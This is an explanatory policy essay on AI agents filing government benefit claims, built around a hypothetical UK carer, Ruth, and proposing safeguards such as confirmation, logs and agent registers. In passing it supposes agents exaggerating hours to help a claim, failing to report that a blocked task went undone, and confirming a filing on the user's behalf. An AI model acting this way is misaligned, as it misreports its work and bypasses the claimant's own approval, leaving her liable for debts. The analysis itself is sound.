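GOV.UK Chat still only gives information. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes plans to move "from answers to actions". The team was exploring simple transactions inside the chat, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service was still experimenting with agents that complete tasks for users.

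The UK government's August 2025 press release, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, describes a separate, more ambitious British project in which agents would fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. When someone moves house, an agent might update their driving licence, register them to vote and sign them up with a doctor. Using the service would be optional, and the government hoped to offer it nationwide from late 2027 if trials went well. DSIT's tender notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), was for a more modest product that gives tailored guidance in the GOV.UK app, starting with people looking for work.

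The technology department chose Anthropic to help build it. The company's announcement covers career advice, training and directing people to the right service, but doesn't mention filing claims. It does promise "tailored advice", which GOV.UK Chat is meant to avoid giving. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that the pilot should begin in 2026.

America.gov can guide people through an application but can't file it, Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. People can also upload a letter from an agency and ask questions about it. The site's operators plan to add tasks in 2027, including enrolling in Medicare and applying for a passport. The president's order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year but leaves out tax filing with the IRS, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't*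 (2026). Some former officials propose going further by changing the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in benefits, Robles (2026) reports in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*.

Diia.AI already does more than either assistant, because it issues documents inside a chat. *RADAR*, a World Bank study (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), quotes the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying the aim is for "just one request or a single voice message" to be enough to get a result. It doesn't say whether an official takes part. But issuing a document can be a much smaller step than awarding a benefit, since the state may only be copying out facts it has already recorded.

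None of these systems appears to award benefits without an official, but a government could end up doing so by combining two tools that each look harmless. If an AI agent filed the application and a system like Canada's visa tool found the applicant eligible, no person would have read the application before that finding.

### Four choices in Ruth's claim

Suppose Ruth gives an agent access to her payslips and bank account and tells it, "I look after my mum and work part-time. Claim whatever I can get."

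The agent first has to choose a benefit. Carer's Allowance is the obvious one, but Universal Credit also includes an extra amount for carers. The choice can also affect Ruth's mother, who could lose any extra amount for severe disability in her Pension Credit once the DWP starts paying Ruth. The family bears the loss from a bad choice, and nobody is accountable for it because a bad choice isn't a false statement.

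Next the agent has to classify Ruth's income. Her bank statements show that she pays a neighbour £20 a week, and the agent enters this as a care cost, which brings her within the earnings limit. If the money was for groceries, the claim is false and her earnings are £208, which is over the limit. Ruth answers to the DWP for that statement, although she never told anyone the £20 was for care.

The agent also has to decide which period to describe. If it uses Ruth's last four payslips and all four are from normal weeks, the form shows steady earnings of £188 after deductions. Every figure is correct, but the form omits the week at £234. If an official discovers the busy weeks a year later and decides not to average her pay, she owes £864.50. Backdating raises a similar problem, because a request for three extra months implies that she was already providing 35 hours of care a week, which payslips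 can't show. She would be answerable for both mistakes.

Finally, the agent decides whether to submit the claim. It might compare Ruth's take-home pay of £214 with the limit of £204 and tell her she has nothing to claim. The DWP then receives no statement and makes no determination. Ruth loses her chance of an award because of a calculation the agent did for her.

So Ruth is formally responsible for everything in the claim, including choices she didn't know the software had made. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) notes that lawyers call the person who gives an instruction the "principal" and the software the "agent". Those terms don't make the software a legal person or settle who pays when it makes a mistake.

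A fairer arrangement would separate responsibility for the facts from responsibility for their legal classification. Ruth knows whom she pays, how much and what for, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for reporting that correctly. She may not know whether the law counts the payment as a care cost. If she gave the agent the right facts and it misclassified them, the agent's operator is better placed to prevent the mistake and should bear more of the cost. That would need a change in the law, or at least a contract in which the operator accepted the responsibility.

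### The authority's assistant or the claimant's own

Who runs the agent matters a great deal. If the DWP ran it, Ruth could use it for free, and it could read her wages directly from payroll data. The department could also update it as soon as a rule changed.

But the DWP would be helping Ruth claim money that it has to pay, and it also looks for overpayments. This conflict of interest could bias the assistant even if nobody intended it to. For example, if managers judged the assistant by how few of its claims led to overpayments, the easiest way to improve the score would be to discourage claims from carers whose pay varies.

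Ruth might also be less frank with it. She could worry that if she asked what would happen if she took home £260 one week, the department would treat the question as a report of her earnings. That worry would be greater if the assistant remembered earlier conversations, as the British one will. Anthropic says that users will control what it remembers and can opt out. At launch, people could ask America.gov questions without identifying themselves, but the president's order provides for signing in through Login.gov, the government's identity service. Bureaucracy Times points out that the order promises not to create a central system of records but doesn't specify what logs the shared login will leave.

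The agencies that run GOV.UK Chat and America.gov don't decide benefit claims, which reduces the conflict of interest. The conflict would return if the department that decides claims could set the assistant's targets or read its conversations.

An agent that Ruth chooses herself has no benefits budget to protect. It could suggest backdating whenever she might qualify and explain her busy weeks in a covering note, much as a good welfare adviser would. But it might also exaggerate to help the claim succeed. If Ruth says that she provides "about 33 hours, maybe more", the agent might enter 35.

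The best agents may also cost money. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT's Dots Reach Plus and the UK* reports that OpenAI is bringing its dots to the UK on paid plans. Dots are assistants that keep working after the user closes the app. People who need £86.45 a week are among the least likely to pay for a subscription, so two carers with the same rights could get different amounts because one had better software.

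Help is already unequal. Jordan and colleagues describe how people in many poorer countries rely on accountants, cybercafé staff and informal brokers to use online services. They suggest that governments might subsidise access to AI agents. Paying an independent charity to run an agent would also deal with the conflict of interest, provided the charity's funding didn't depend on keeping claims down.

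### How far outside agents can get

An agent is no use to Ruth if it can't get through the government's website. Jordan and colleagues compared how well AI describes public services in 166 countries with how well it can access them. They asked four chatbots about 20 services and scored the answers out of 10 for how well official sources supported them, how specific and detailed they were, and how clearly they indicated uncertainty. They also had agents try to get a birth certificate online, stopping where the site required a login. Some agents read the page's code, while others used screenshots.

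The chatbots' average score was higher than the agents' in every country, by a mean of 2.37 points. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. Britain came fifth overall with 7.77 and the United States 40th with 7.03. A United Nations index of digital government explained 69% of the variation in the chatbot scores but only about a quarter of the variation in the agent scores. A country's online services can therefore work well for people but be hard for agents to use.

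This is better evidence about finding a service than about filing a claim. The agents tried only one service and never went past the login, and ordering a birth certificate involves none of the choices in Ruth's claim. The tests also date from spring 2026, and newer agents can probably navigate a confusing site more easily.

Even a more capable agent shouldn't be able to get past a security check. Jordan and colleagues think that barriers at login, payment and identity verification may be working as they should, so a low score isn't always a fault. They want citizens to be able to give an agent a digital power of attorney, perhaps with a register of certified agents, so that sites could admit authorised agents and keep out the rest.

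They also warn that when a site blocks an agent, the user may learn only that the task wasn't completed. If the agent didn't make even that clear, Ruth could believe she had claimed. If she already qualified and discovered the failure five months later, three months of backdating would still leave her without about two months of payments, or roughly £750.

Other agents work inside the user's own browser, and a website may not be able to tell them apart from the user. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is at the keyboard. If the DWP required agents to identify themselves, it might not detect those that failed to do so.

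### Confirmation before filing

Loosemore proposes two kinds of safeguard. If an agent identifies itself, the service should check who runs it and what the person allowed it to do, and keep a record. Before any important action, whether a person or an agent seems to be taking it, the service should apply limits and ask the person again whether to go ahead. Afterwards it should provide a receipt and a way to undo the action. Early payment schemes suggest how some of these parts could fit together, but he doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits.

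For Ruth, this could mean a readable summary before the claim goes in, a request to confirm it, a period in which she can withdraw, and a log of what the agent did. An agent in her browser could press "yes" itself, so the DWP would have to ask her to confirm another way. Email might not be enough, because an always-on assistant may be reading her inbox.

Even if the question reaches Ruth, she may approve the summary without reading it. People often do little checking when AI gives them a convenient answer. Jordan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people clicked on a source inside an AI search summary in only 1% of visits. People might be more careful with a declaration that could lead to a debt than with a search result. But Ruth would be checking the work of software she used because she found the rules difficult, and even caseworkers who knew the benefits system often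 accepted a chatbot's wrong suggestions.

A better confirmation would ask Ruth for a fact instead of her approval. She could quickly answer yes to "Is this summary correct?" without checking it. If the software instead asked "What did you take home in your busiest week since September?", she would have to type £260, and the software could detect that the form was missing something. The summary should also show what the agent inferred, for example that it treated the £20 as a care cost because of a bank payment. Planted errors could test claimants as well as officials. If few people noticed them in practice claims, a ticked box would be poor evidence that Ruth knew what she was declaring.

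A right to withdraw also has a flaw, because Ruth might lose her original claim date if she withdrew a faulty claim and filed again. It would be better to let her correct the claim, at least until an official decides it, while keeping the original date and facing no penalty for honest mistakes she fixes.

The log is most useful in a dispute. It could show that Ruth told the agent about her extra shifts and that the agent left them out. The DWP would then have little reason to add a £50 penalty, although she would still owe any overpayment. The log should record the facts she gave, the agent's entries and her approvals. The DWP doesn't need the rest of the conversation, which might include questions about shifts she never worked.

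### More claims for the same officials

Filing agents could also greatly increase the number of claims. Loosemore reports that objections to property tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began to file them. That platform acted for people who had already decided to object, so agents that look for entitlements on their own could add more claims.

For benefits, much of this increase might be welcome, because many people who qualify never claim. But officials would have to decide the extra claims. If the number of claims doubled and the DWP hired nobody, officials would have half as long for each one, for example 10 minutes instead of 20. The department would then be tempted to have AI summarise the claims. One system would determine which of Ruth's facts went into her claim, and another would determine which of those the official read first. An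 official who suspected something was missing could phone Ruth to ask about her shifts, but few would have time with only 10 minutes per claim.
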